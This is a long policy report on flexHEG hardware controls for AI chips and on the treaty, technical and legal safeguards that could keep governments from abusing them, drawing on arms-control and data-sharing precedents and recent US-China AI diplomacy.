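# Safeguards against government abuse of hardware controls on AI chips

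## What the chips could do, and what power that would give a government

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed security system for the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The system could prove to outsiders how a chip's owner has used the chip, and block uses that some authority has forbidden. The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the original concept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed it further. That paper is the first part of a three-part report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency.

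Supporters want these controls because they would let rival states make agreements about AI and check that the other side keeps them. But whoever controls the system could watch, restrict or cut off the people and countries that depend on the chips, and Petrie and colleagues concede that a global version would have "significant potential for abuse". The safeguards under discussion include treaty promises, shared power to sign rule changes, technical limits in the device, national law and constitutional rights. The powers they would have to restrain depend on how the device works and how governments configure it.

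### How the device would work

An AI chip, typically a graphics processing unit (GPU), does the arithmetic for training a model and answering users' requests. In the flexHEG design, a manufacturer seals each chip and its memory inside a casing called the secure enclosure, along with an auxiliary processor called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions passing between the chip and the outside world go through the guarantee processor, which can also read part of the chip's internal state.

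The enclosure protects both processors from tampering. If its sensors detect an attempt to break in, a circuit erases the secret keys inside. A stricter version also blows microscopic fuses on the AI chip, permanently disabling it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that reports about past use need only an enclosure that shows traces of tampering, because an owner who altered many chips would risk discovery. Guarantees about future use need the self-disabling version, since an owner could otherwise remove the controls and keep using the chip. The designers keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A government that wanted to stop a chip remotely would therefore need another method.

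The guarantee processor holds a private cryptographic key and uses it to sign statements about the chip's work. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a statement came from that device and that nobody has changed it. Suppose three devices contribute X, Y and Z arithmetic operations to the training of one model. The processors can combine their signed statements into one statement that training took X + Y + Z operations, or reveal to an outsider only that it took fewer than some limit L. An owner can also prove that a data centre had no capacity left for a secret training run, if the signed statements about permitted work and idle time account for all of its capacity.

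The detailed logs stay private only if a program can answer the inspectors' question. If it can't, as with many definitions of a "safe" model, the owner may have to let inspectors read the logs. The computation also doesn't reveal the user's intent. A chip that searches software for security flaws does the same computation whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

The guarantee processor runs on firmware, low-level software that an authorised party can replace. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices might have to install an update about every three months, and that a guarantee processor without one would block its chip. Both the interval and who may write the updates are adjustable, and the writer could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

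Dalrymple's original version gave officials a much smaller role. Chips would have enforced an agreed set of rules by themselves and sent nothing back to any authority. Those rules would also have limited what later rules could demand. No government would have needed to know who owned a chip or where it was. The 2025 report, which Dalrymple co-wrote, describes key parts of this as infeasible for early versions. Nobody could yet trust the enclosures without occasional inspections, and inspectors need a register of who owns each chip and where it is.

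### Reporting, common rules and case-by-case control

A verification-only chip can prove claims about its use but cannot block any use. A developer might show, for example, that training a new model took less compute than an agreed limit. If the developer exceeds the limit or refuses to provide proof, the penalty has to come from outside the chip, perhaps through sanctions or an end to chip sales.

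Under a ruleset, the guarantee processors on all covered chips automatically block whatever the rules forbid. For example, they could halt any training run above a certain size unless the model has passed a safety test. Because the same rules apply to everyone, whoever writes them cannot easily single out one user.

Discretionary enforcement lacks that protection. An authority makes decisions about particular chips or users, usually by granting or withholding an operating licence. This is a signed, time-limited permission without which the chip will not run, or will not run certain work. A government might let a licence lapse after learning that smugglers have the chips, but it could also do so because the chips belong to a political opponent's company.

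A middle course is for owners to voluntarily lock their chips into a set of rules for a fixed period and prove to others that they have done so.

A government's power would also depend on how many chips carried the controls. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes targeted from comprehensive deployment. A targeted scheme might cover only chips exported to countries where buyers are likely to resell them, and require those chips to verify their location. A comprehensive scheme would cover all new AI chips for data centres, so that even a stolen chip would not run a forbidden training job. Aarne and Petrie would keep the enforcement functions off personal communication devices, and they expect that consumer GPUs could stay exempt.

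Comprehensive deployment would also bring monitoring outside the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose registers of chips, data centres, chip factories and some manufacturing equipment, random on-site inspections, and possibly cameras trained on installed clusters. They expect intelligence agencies to look for cheating, and list surveillance of adversaries' AI researchers among the methods. Limits inside the guarantee processor would not restrict any of this monitoring.

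### Why states might want it

The case for flexHEGs rests on distrust between rival governments, which hesitate to restrain their own AI industries without proof that the others are doing the same. But ordinary inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. A neutral inspector who reported only whether each country was complying would solve the problem, though no institution exists that all the major powers would trust with the job. FlexHEGs are meant to fill that role.

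Petrie and colleagues name several dangers that might lead states to negotiate. Terrorists could use advanced models to develop cyber or biological weapons, which is an argument for tracking chips and keeping models on approved hardware. Developers racing each other could lose control of highly autonomous systems, and verifiable limits on training might slow the race. Armed forces could deploy unreliable AI because they fear an enemy will do so first. A state that pulled far ahead in AI might threaten its rivals' security, giving them a reason to attack early.

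Would such an agreement last? Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple game between two blocs. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe that harms both sides, at 0. Let W be the value of winning, D the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and p the probability that the side which defects first goes on to win. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

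W × (1 − D) × p < 1.

With W at 1.5 and D at 0.1, cooperation is stable if p stays below 0.74. If W is 2, the threshold drops to about 0.56.

The model assumes that cooperation keeps its full value, so it leaves out the harm of being coerced through the system itself. Suppose fear of coercion lowered the value of staying in the agreement from 1 to 0.8, with W at 1.5 and D at 0.1 as before. The threshold for p would then fall from 0.74 to about 0.59. These numbers are only illustrative, but safeguards against abuse may affect whether states would keep to an agreement, as well as how it would treat individuals.

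The proposal rests on the assumption, which Petrie and colleagues state openly, that AI could prove as dangerous as nuclear technology. They argue that governments convinced of such a danger would impose some form of oversight anyway. FlexHEGs could make that oversight more private, more transparent and, if states chose, multilateral. This is a reasonable argument for preferring FlexHEGs to cruder controls, but it is less reassuring about abuse, because the hardware would still be there if the danger receded or a less scrupulous government took office. The chips might also be adopted before there is alarm on a nuclear scale, since the path to adoption that Petrie and colleagues sketch starts with commercial demand for security and with US export controls.

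### What exists and what is still a proposal

The components are at very different stages of development. Ansari's April 2026 survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty mechanisms on a scale from currently deployable to speculative.

Attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and software, is already in commercial use. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, has keys that the manufacturer fuses into the hardware, and it checks the signature on its firmware at start-up. Nvidia built these features to protect customers' data in shared clouds, and they do not defend the GPU against someone with physical access to it. According to Ansari, they also did not yet cover jobs that run across several GPUs, and training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands.

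Location checks need engineering more than new research. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The checks can usually identify only the country a chip is in, although a server close to the chip could locate it much more precisely.

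Researchers have also studied graded throttling, in which a chip slows down instead of stopping. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, a US research organisation, that cuts a GPU to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. The idea has a precedent in a commercial Intel product that enables chip features by licence, but the survey lists hardware off-switches and remote disablement among the mechanisms that still need research and development.

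The complete flexHEG remains a proposal. According to Ansari, nobody had fabricated the design or tested it against physical attack as of April 2026. Petrie and Aarne set 2027 as the goal for large-scale deployment, but their own figures for built-in hardware point to a later date. They allow 1 to 4 years to change the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to lose their value at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the changeover would have finished between about the beginning of 2029 and early 2033. Meeting the 2027 goal would therefore require retrofitted parts or firmware changes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also predicts that older chips will run for years with limited guarantees or none, and governments that own such chips would escape the controls, as would any other owner.

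One government may also gain a crude way to switch chips off before the technology exists to share that control among several parties. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to modify the firmware of existing chips so that the chips need occasional authorisation from a manufacturer or a regulator. By contrast, Ansari rates as speculative, with no prototype, a mechanism that would let a large training run start only after several parties had signed it. The flexHEG proposal relies on similar shared signing to prevent abuse.

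### Four kinds of abuse

A government could use the controls against its own residents or users abroad, and a coalition could use them against a single state. A government that publicly supports the rules could also secretly exempt itself from them. The table compares these abuses across the main configurations. Aarne and Petrie describe several of these routes to abuse, and the others follow from how each configuration works.

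| Configuration | Government against its own residents | Government against foreign users | Coalition against one state | Government secretly exempting itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification-only | Orders intrusive reports and punishes refusal under ordinary law | Makes chip sales conditional on intrusive reports | Demands proof from one state and sanctions it for refusing | Declares chips missing and moves them to a secret data centre |
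| Common ruleset | Persuades the other signing states to accept a repressive rule | Wins support for a rule that burdens foreign users' models | Slows a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses | Keeps older, looser rules running on some of its chips |
| Discretionary, one government in control | Lets a critic's or competitor's licence lapse | Cuts off one customer or a whole country | Presses the licensing government to cut off the target | Issues licences to itself that others cannot easily detect |
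| Discretionary, a licence from any one of several governments is enough | Seizes the chips or punishes the user, since a foreign licence could keep them running | Succeeds only if every other licensing government also refuses | Agrees among all licensing governments to refuse | Licenses its own forbidden work without asking the rest |

Verification-only hardware gives a government the least power. Aarne and Petrie argue that users would always know what they were verifying and could refuse an unlawful demand, and that a state intent on surveillance can already carry it out by other means. But the right to refuse protects users only as far as courts uphold it. Easy, reliable proof could also lead officials to ask for more, because they could demand from thousands of firms information that once required a visit to each. Aarne and Petrie partly concede this, writing that flexHEGs might make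 some reporting requirements easier to impose.

A device configured only for verification could later receive a blocking function if it must accept new firmware. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that verification without forced updates would best keep to the spirit of Dalrymple's idea. However, nobody could then compel owners to repair security flaws.

Applying the same rules to everyone makes it harder to persecute an individual, but it concentrates power in the hands of the rule-makers. Petrie and colleagues write that they "can also very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices". A rule that applies to everyone on paper can still target one country, for example by restricting a type of chip that only that country uses.

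Discretionary control is the most dangerous configuration for individual users. A chip's owner could block an incoming order to stop, so the only reliable way to turn a chip off remotely is to make it depend on a licence that needs renewal. The licensing authority can then shut down the chip by not renewing the licence. Sharing the licensing power among governments protects users against any one of them, but if a single signature is enough to permit work, each government can approve its own work, as the last row of the table shows.

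### Warnings in the literature

Researchers who favour governing computing power have warned about these dangers themselves. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) stress the risk of centralised control over an increasingly important technology. According to Ansari's summary, they are also concerned about threats to personal privacy, leaks of strategic and commercial information, and the possibility that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse tools such as chip registries. The warning about misuse applies even to schemes that never block a computation.

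Ansari also quotes Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, who warn that intrusive measures "risk infringing on civil liberties" and that central control could entrench existing inequalities of power. The survey adds that established AI firms might capture the regulator, and that controls could suppress academic and open-source research. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states will not accept a switch that gives the few chip-producing countries such leverage over them. These are warnings about what could happen and not documented cases of abuse, since no flexHEGs exist.

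The flexHEG proposal relies mostly on technical and diplomatic safeguards, such as requiring several states' consent for rule changes and setting a baseline ruleset, a fixed minimum of computing that would always remain available. It covers legal safeguards only briefly. Aarne and Petrie want any agreement to deal exclusively with genuine threats to international security. They suggest that member states could promise this and also "add protections to national laws or even constitutions to prevent abuse of the system".

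They say almost nothing about what those protections would contain. They do not specify which uses of the system a law should forbid, whether it would protect foreign users as well as residents, which court would hear a complaint, or what remedy a person would have if officials disabled a chip. Sastry and colleagues go somewhat further, recommending legal limits on the types of control, the information regulators may request and who falls under the rules, as well as procedural checks such as judicial review, whistle-blower protection and public reporting. But they offer these as general principles for compute regulation and did not draft them for a device that can stop working when it doesn't receive a signature.

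## Treaty promises on what the controls may be used for

Governments that agree by treaty to put flexHEGs on their chips could use the same treaty to promise never to use the flexHEGs for certain purposes. They could then write national laws and configure the chips to match. But a treaty ordinarily binds states to each other and gives few direct rights to the people who live in them, so each promise is only useful if somebody can detect a breach and has a reason to respond.

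### What a treaty could contain

Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting what the controls may be used for and which kinds of chips carry them, and protecting users in national law. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds a right to complain and a periodic review. Treaties commonly cover equal treatment and withdrawal, but both become harder when chips keep enforcing old rules after a government changes its position.

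| Commitment | Who could detect a breach | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Use only against genuine threats to international security | Users whose chips stop working; other states, if they can read the orders and the reasons for them | A dispute over whether the threat was genuine, which needs a judge whom both sides accept |
| Controls on specialised AI chips and never on personal devices | Security researchers and rival manufacturers who take consumer products apart | Public exposure, and possibly import bans on the devices |
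| Equal treatment of states | Inspectors who compare firmware across countries; users in a state that a rule singles out | Other states refuse new rules or stop complying |
| A duty to enact domestic protections | Anyone can check whether a law exists, but only local users and lawyers can tell whether courts apply it | Criticism from other members, or loss of some benefits of membership |
| A right for users to complain | The person whose complaint officials ignore | A ruling, if the treaty creates a body that can make one |
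| Periodic review of the powers | All members, because a missed review is public | The powers lapse if the treaty sets an expiry date |
| Orderly withdrawal | All members, if the treaty requires notice | Negotiation or further departures, while installed chips may still follow the old rules |

The first commitment is a purpose limitation, a legal rule that lets officials use a power only for the purpose it was granted for. Its value depends on who decides what counts as a threat. If each government decides for itself, a government that fears its opposition could describe a dissident group's AI model as a danger to international security.

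A stricter treaty would list the only threats that the controls may be used against. The list could start with the dangers that Aarne and Petrie want flexHEGs to address: misuse by rogue actors, loss of control, unsafe AI weapons and threats to strategic stability. The first three exclude ordinary politics and commercial rivalry. The fourth is much broader, because Aarne and Petrie treat one state's lead in AI as a possible danger to other states. They discuss capping the computing power that goes into the leading state's models, or expecting that state to share its models. A coalition that slowed down the leading state's chips could therefore claim to be acting within the treaty, so the list would protect a dissident better than a state that had pulled ahead.

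Limits on what the controls may be used for are also hard to check, because a chip can record that it received an order and who signed it, but not why an official gave it. Checking would be much easier if the treaty required a written reason for every restriction on a particular user and let someone outside the government read it.

The limit on chip types would have to change as chips improve, and Aarne and Petrie expect states to renegotiate it continually. As evidence that a workable definition is possible, they cite the US export-control definition of AI chips, since smuggling replaced legal workarounds after officials revised it in October 2023. However, personal devices are also getting faster, so a definition based only on performance would eventually cover equipment in people's homes. Nvidia's best gaming GPUs are already not dramatically weaker for AI than its data-centre products.

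Aarne and Petrie's reasons for exempting consumer chips are mostly practical. So many uncontrolled chips already exist that restricting new sales would hardly hamper an attacker, and it would hurt trade and access to computing. The argument about existing stocks would weaken as the old chips wore out. To protect personal devices permanently, a treaty would need to exclude them in a separate clause that a change to the performance threshold could not override.

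A state could breach equal treatment by exempting itself, or by hiding a weakness in the chips that it sells to others. Against hidden weaknesses, Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart and test about one finished device in every thousand. If a manufacturer had altered 1,000 devices, the probability that at least one would fall into the sample is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63.

If it had altered only 100, the probability would drop to about 0.10. Sampling would therefore work better against sabotage of a whole country's supply than against a few altered chips meant for one laboratory. Aarne and Petrie also want officials to assign devices to buyers at random, so that a saboteur could not choose who received the altered ones.

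Rules that are worded the same for every state but affect states unequally are harder to deal with. Aarne and Petrie know of no clear mechanism that would guarantee neutral rules, and they doubt that anyone could translate a ban on favouring particular states into precise instructions for a chip. A treaty could still contain such a ban, but people would have to judge whether a rule broke it.

For some years, people would also have to do most of the detecting. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty, including on-chip meters that count operations, are the least mature. Existing and recent regulation in the European Union (EU) and the US has relied on companies to report their own computing figures. Early inspectors would look mainly for secret training runs, so they might not notice a government that misused the controls openly under its own law.

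Withdrawal is usually a state's last protection against a treaty that is being used against it. In a verification-only agreement, a dissatisfied state could stop providing proof and its chips would continue to work. Under a common ruleset, the rules would still constrain its chips after it left. Aarne and Petrie note that a state with its own semiconductor industry could leave gradually by making chips without the controls. A state that imports its chips would not have this option. They add that members could deliberately spread the supply chain so that no state or bloc could produce chips alone, which would make leaving harder for everyone.

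A withdrawal clause would therefore have to cover the chips already installed, perhaps by releasing them to a baseline ruleset. It would also have to cover an abusive government that leaves to escape its promises but keeps the power to license chips at home. Unless the treaty obliged that government to disable the licensing system first, it could withdraw and keep using the system without the treaty's limits.

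### A multilateral process and four safeguards

*The Open-Weight Paradox* describes in more detail how an international body might supervise such a treaty. The body would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. It would receive signed reports from chips about the total computing used in training, the AI model's type and size, whether the developer had completed safety tests, and any declared limits on where and how people could use the model. It would check these reports automatically and hold further reviews on a fixed schedule.

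An operator would face closer scrutiny if its pattern of computing did not match what it had declared, a credible outsider reported a forbidden use, reports did not arrive, or a training run exceeded an agreed size. The operator would first have to correct the problem under closer monitoring. If it did not, it could lose its certification and, as a result, some of its access to other controlled systems. The body would refer serious or repeated cases to a multilateral enforcement body, and member states could respond together with export controls or by cutting off access to shared computing.

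All of these triggers concern what the operator of the chips has done. A government could disable a newspaper's chips without setting off any of them, because the computing, the reports and the size of the training run could all comply with the rules. A hostile government could also exploit some of the triggers by arranging a complaint about a rival's company and then demanding closer scrutiny of it. To restrain governments, the process also needs triggers for their conduct, such as a refusal to explain why a licence has lapsed.

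*The Open-Weight Paradox* does take abuse seriously. It cites a 2024 analysis by Vipra, who argues that effective hardware controls would let governments monitor and shut down computing that they find inconvenient. Vipra considers this likely because surveillance technologies tend to spread from their original purpose to others. The paper responds with four safeguards:

- Blocking functions, particularly slowing chips remotely, revoking licences and restricting locations, should need authorisation from several parties.
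- Every licence, verification and enforcement action should go into a log that reveals any later alteration, and independent auditors should be able to examine it.
- The powers should expire unless the members renew them.
- Civil society organisations should have formal seats in the oversight system, access to the audit logs, and the right to challenge decisions before independent review bodies.

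The log and the right to challenge decisions would do the most for individual users, because together they would let someone other than a government discover an abuse and bring a case. In an ordinary treaty, both steps depend on another state taking an interest. But a log can contain only official actions, so it would not show that a minister had telephoned a cloud company and asked it to drop a customer. The review bodies would also need members whom governments could not dismiss and the power to order a chip switched back on, but the proposal provides for neither. It also matters who would choose the civil society organisations, because governments that control such groups at home could nominate friendly ones.

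Expiry dates help only if renewal is uncertain. Members that came to depend on the controls would probably renew them routinely. An expiry date combined with a published account of every use since the last renewal would at least give opponents facts to argue from.

The paper also proposes starting with limited rules that would not restrict what people could train or how they deployed it. These rules would require a signed record of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations so that nobody could copy them freely, and make chips report at intervals. A chip that missed a report would lose some capability but would not shut down immediately. Later additions would have to go through the multilateral process, which would make it easier to see when the rules' purpose was expanding. Regional authorities, perhaps under the African Union or the Association of Southeast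 Asian Nations, would check compliance and handle disputes, so that countries without a chip industry would have a forum in their own region.

### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already combines intrusive international inspection with protection for the owners of the inspected sites. It bans chemical weapons, and an organisation in The Hague checks that member states comply. Inspectors routinely visit facilities that governments have declared. A member state that suspects another of cheating can also request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of almost any site.

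The access clause requires the inspected state to allow the greatest degree of access it can, taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights and on searches and seizures. The state may negotiate with the inspectors over which rooms and documents they see. But it may not use these protections to conceal a violation, and if it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way.

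Another clause guards against misuse of the inspections themselves. The organisation's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. A similar clause in a chip treaty would let members reject a demand for proof that was really meant to expose a competitor's secrets.

The Convention also requires each member to pass laws forbidding people in its territory to do what the treaty forbids the state to do, but it leaves the protection of those inspected largely to each country's existing constitution. The US added its own terms in a 1998 implementing law. Officials must first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses, they need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection. The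 president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security.

These terms show that a state can accept foreign inspection without giving up judicial control of searches. They would work fairly well for data centre visits, where inspectors also seek entry and an owner can ask for a warrant. But they fit operating licences badly, because a government can decline to renew a licence without searching anything, which leaves no obvious point for a judge to become involved. A chip treaty would have to create one, for example by requiring notice and a hearing before a licence lapses.

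The Convention's protections help a state and its companies resist foreign inspectors, but a chip's owner may need protection from its own government, which would be the one invoking the constitutional clause. The Convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, yet no state requested one in the Convention's first 25 years, although members accused each other of serious violations. A remedy that requires one government to formally accuse another may go unused even when a chemical attack is at issue, and governments would probably be even less willing to start a dispute over a foreign company's disabled chips.

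### Overseers for terrorist-finance data

An agreement between the EU and the US on access to payment records puts its safeguards much closer to the daily use of the power. Shortly after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began ordering a provider of financial messaging services to hand over records of international payments. When the provider moved part of its storage to Europe in 2010, the Treasury needed European cooperation to continue. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement and accepted a revised one, which came into force that August. Europe could bargain because it could still withhold the data. States that want safeguards in a chip treaty would likewise do better to negotiate them before installing the chips.

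The agreement restricts use of the data to investigating terrorism and its financing. Analysts may run a search only if they have reason to believe that its subject is connected with terrorism. Independent overseers, one of whom the European Commission appoints, review the searches as they happen and afterwards. They can ask an analyst for more justification and block a search that appears to break the rules. Either side may suspend the agreement at once if the other breaches it.

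For flexHEGs, the equivalent would be an overseer who saw each proposed licence refusal, with its written reason, before it took effect. The overseer would decide whether that particular refusal was consistent with the treaty's vague promise about purpose. This would work only for discretionary enforcement, because a common ruleset produces no individual orders to examine.

The two sides also review the agreement together. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers the sixth review, for the three years to November 2021. Two Commission officials and representatives of two data protection authorities made up the European team. The team sent the Treasury a questionnaire, chose a random sample of searches to verify, and spent two days in Washington, where it spoke to the overseers and the provider's auditor.

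The Commission was "broadly" satisfied with the EU-US agreement, according to Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement*. An earlier review also found the safeguards convincing and in some respects better than the agreement required. The random sample gives these results more weight than a government's own assurances would have.

But the reviewers depended heavily on the Treasury, the institution under review. Much of their information came from its written answers and from conversations with its staff. Most of the team had taken part in the previous review, so they chose to spend the time on documents instead of revisiting the overseers' offices or watching a demonstration of searches. They had to sign non-disclosure agreements, with possible criminal or civil penalties, and the Treasury read the report before publication to identify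 sensitive material. The European Commission says that none of this hampered the work. In the second review, in 2012, the teams did not check the system against its log files.

The European side also benefits from the power it reviews. European authorities made 15 requests for searches in the first six months of the agreement and 508 in the period covered by the sixth review. Those 508 requests produced 47,845 leads, and the Treasury volunteered another 10,884. The Commission had good reason to value the programme, which may have made it a less demanding reviewer. Members of a chip treaty could be in a similar position if each relied on the others to disable the chips of its own smugglers and suspected terrorists.

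Another limit is that the overseers see only the searches that pass through the Treasury's system. They could therefore do nothing in 2013 about press reports that the US National Security Agency had obtained the provider's data by other means. The European Parliament responded to the reports by calling for the agreement to be suspended. The Commission consulted the US government, concluded that there was no evidence of a breach, and left the agreement in force. Overseers of chip licences would likewise not see spying on a data centre by ordinary means.

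### Would other states respond to a breach?

Both precedents depend on a government's willingness to confront a partner. We can also examine that willingness with the game Aarne and Petrie use to test whether an agreement would last. In that game, cooperation is worth 1 and remains stable if W × (1 − D) × p < 1, where W is the value of winning the AI race, D is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the first defector's chance of winning. If W is 1.5 and D is 0.1, p must stay below 0.74 for cooperation to remain stable.

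The inputs are judgements. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a middle value between states that want as much territory and wealth as possible and states that are mostly content with their present position. For the risk, they started from a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. They raised that to 10 per cent because they expect an unregulated race to be more dangerous than the average future, and because the survey question left out smaller catastrophes such as a great-power war.

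If the danger is high enough, nobody gains by defecting even with certain victory. This happens when D exceeds 1 − 1 ÷ W, which is one-third for W = 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1 ÷ W, but that does not follow from their inequality.)

The type of agreement affects p. With verification-only chips, the other side can drop its own restraint as soon as it detects cheating, so the first defector's chance stays fairly close to 0.5. Under a common ruleset, a state that had secretly found a way round the controls could race ahead while its rival's chips still enforced the limits. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable. It also gives governments the least power over users, so in this respect the agreement they favour for stability also protects better against abuse.

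In the model, a state that already leads has less reason to join. With W at 1.5, a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning without an agreement would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to make membership more attractive. These could easily be looser rules for the leader, at the expense of equal treatment.

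Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction. If defeat has a value of 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold for p falls from 0.74 to about 0.68. This makes the agreement somewhat more fragile but doesn't change the general conclusion.

A more serious omission for preventing abuse is that the model covers only one kind of breach, in which a state develops AI that the agreement forbids and its rival responds because it fears losing the race. A government that uses the controls to silence critics at home gains no lead in that race. It might even slow its own AI industry, so its rival would have little reason to object.

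Extending the model slightly shows how large the obstacle is. Let h be the harm to one state, on the same scale, when its partner abuses the partner's own residents. The state might be harmed because it cares about those people or fears a bad precedent. If it tolerates the abuse, it keeps a value of 1 − h. If it ends the agreement and enters an even race, it can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.675. It would therefore do better to leave only if h were greater than 0.325, or about a third of the agreement's full value. The actual threshold would be higher, because leaving would not necessarily stop the abuse.

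Greater danger makes this worse, because the fear of catastrophe that holds the agreement together also makes its members more tolerant of each other's repression. If D were one-third, for example, the value of an even race would fall to 0.5 and h would have to exceed 0.5.

The numbers are only illustrative, and some abuses would provoke a stronger reaction. A government that secretly exempted its own data centres would directly threaten its rivals, giving them strong reason to look for the violation and respond. If a foreign coalition slowed a state's chips, that state would object, though other members might not support it. The treaty is weakest against a government that abuses the people it governs.

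Milder penalties would help, since a state that would not risk the whole agreement may still accept a small loss. Members could suspend an abusive government's access to shared models or computing, escalating gradually, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes for operators. They would be more likely to act if an independent body's finding triggered the penalty automatically, because no single government would have to start the confrontation. But the paper cites research by Wasil and colleagues, who found that international agreements on dangerous technologies remain hard to enforce when political tensions are high.

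### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Talks between the US and China have not reached any of these questions. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would begin a dialogue on advanced AI by November. They also agreed to set up a channel to alert each other to serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

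Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

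The military pledge resembles a purpose limitation, since it rules out one use of a technology while allowing others. But it restricts only what armed forces do with AI, not what a government may do to other people's chips. The reports also mention no way to verify it. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods could eventually help technical experts on both sides build the trust that a shared chip design would require.

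Hardware is a source of conflict between the two governments. In the days before the summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. As of late November, their next meeting was likely to be at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

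Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. The stability model predicts this behaviour from the stronger side if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is low. The new chip rule also favours American firms. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the US. A treaty that promised equal treatment would have to give up such exemptions.

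## Who must agree before the rules on the chips change

A government can break a treaty promise by ignoring it. The flexHEG designers want to build part of the promise into the chips, so that no government could change the common ruleset without other governments' signatures. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of the idea, described firmware that several parties would sign jointly and renew through regular broadcasts. The strength of this protection depends on how many signatures a change needs and what happens to the chips when the signatures do not arrive.

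### How an update would reach a chip

In the basic scheme that Aarne and Petrie propose, a small group of states or blocs, called approvers, must all agree before the rules change. The manufacturer loads the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly, and the processor accepts new firmware only if every approver has cryptographically signed it.

Suppose the approvers want to require safety tests for smaller training runs. Their engineers first write the new firmware and publish its source code. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests that chip owners could compile the code themselves. Owners could then check that the signed version contains only the rules the governments announced.

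Each approver then signs the rules. In *Governable AI* (2025), a related proposal, the approver plugs a hardware key into a signing terminal. The terminal computes a hash of the rules, which is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. A chip in the hardware key then signs the hash with the approver's private key. The rules and signatures can travel to the AI chip by any route, because the final check would expose any alteration on the way.

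Petrie and Aarne give the check as a short program. The guarantee processor recomputes the hash, discards signatures from anyone not on its list, counts each signer only once, and accepts the update when it finds k valid signatures. Under unanimity, k equals n, the number of approvers. Once the owner installs the update, rollback protection prevents a return to the old rules. The processor keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects older firmware.

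Owners might want to skip an update that restricts them, so each version expires after perhaps three months, measured by a clock in the device. When a version expires, the chip locks down or falls back to the minimal computing that a baseline ruleset allows. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions might last about a month, so that engineers could replace faulty firmware quickly, and that later versions could last longer. The approvers might have to shorten the lifetimes again if AI advanced so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

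A three-month lifetime would let an owner ignore a new rule for up to three months. Very short lifetimes would prevent this but burden operators, particularly those who keep their chips off the internet for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest that these operators could use a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, to receive updates without any information leaving the site.

### What unanimity prevents and what it costs

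Unanimity works best against a rule that serves one government's politics. If a government wanted every covered chip to block models that discussed a banned opposition party, it would need the signatures of its main rivals, and a single refusal would stop it. Even rivals who did not care about the people the rule would silence might refuse because they distrusted the government that proposed it or did not want the rule on their own chips.

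Approvers might also sign in return for a favour. For example, two governments could each accept a rule that the other wanted. Requiring unanimity would not block a rule that every approver favours, and it would not cover licences for single devices unless those also needed several signatures.

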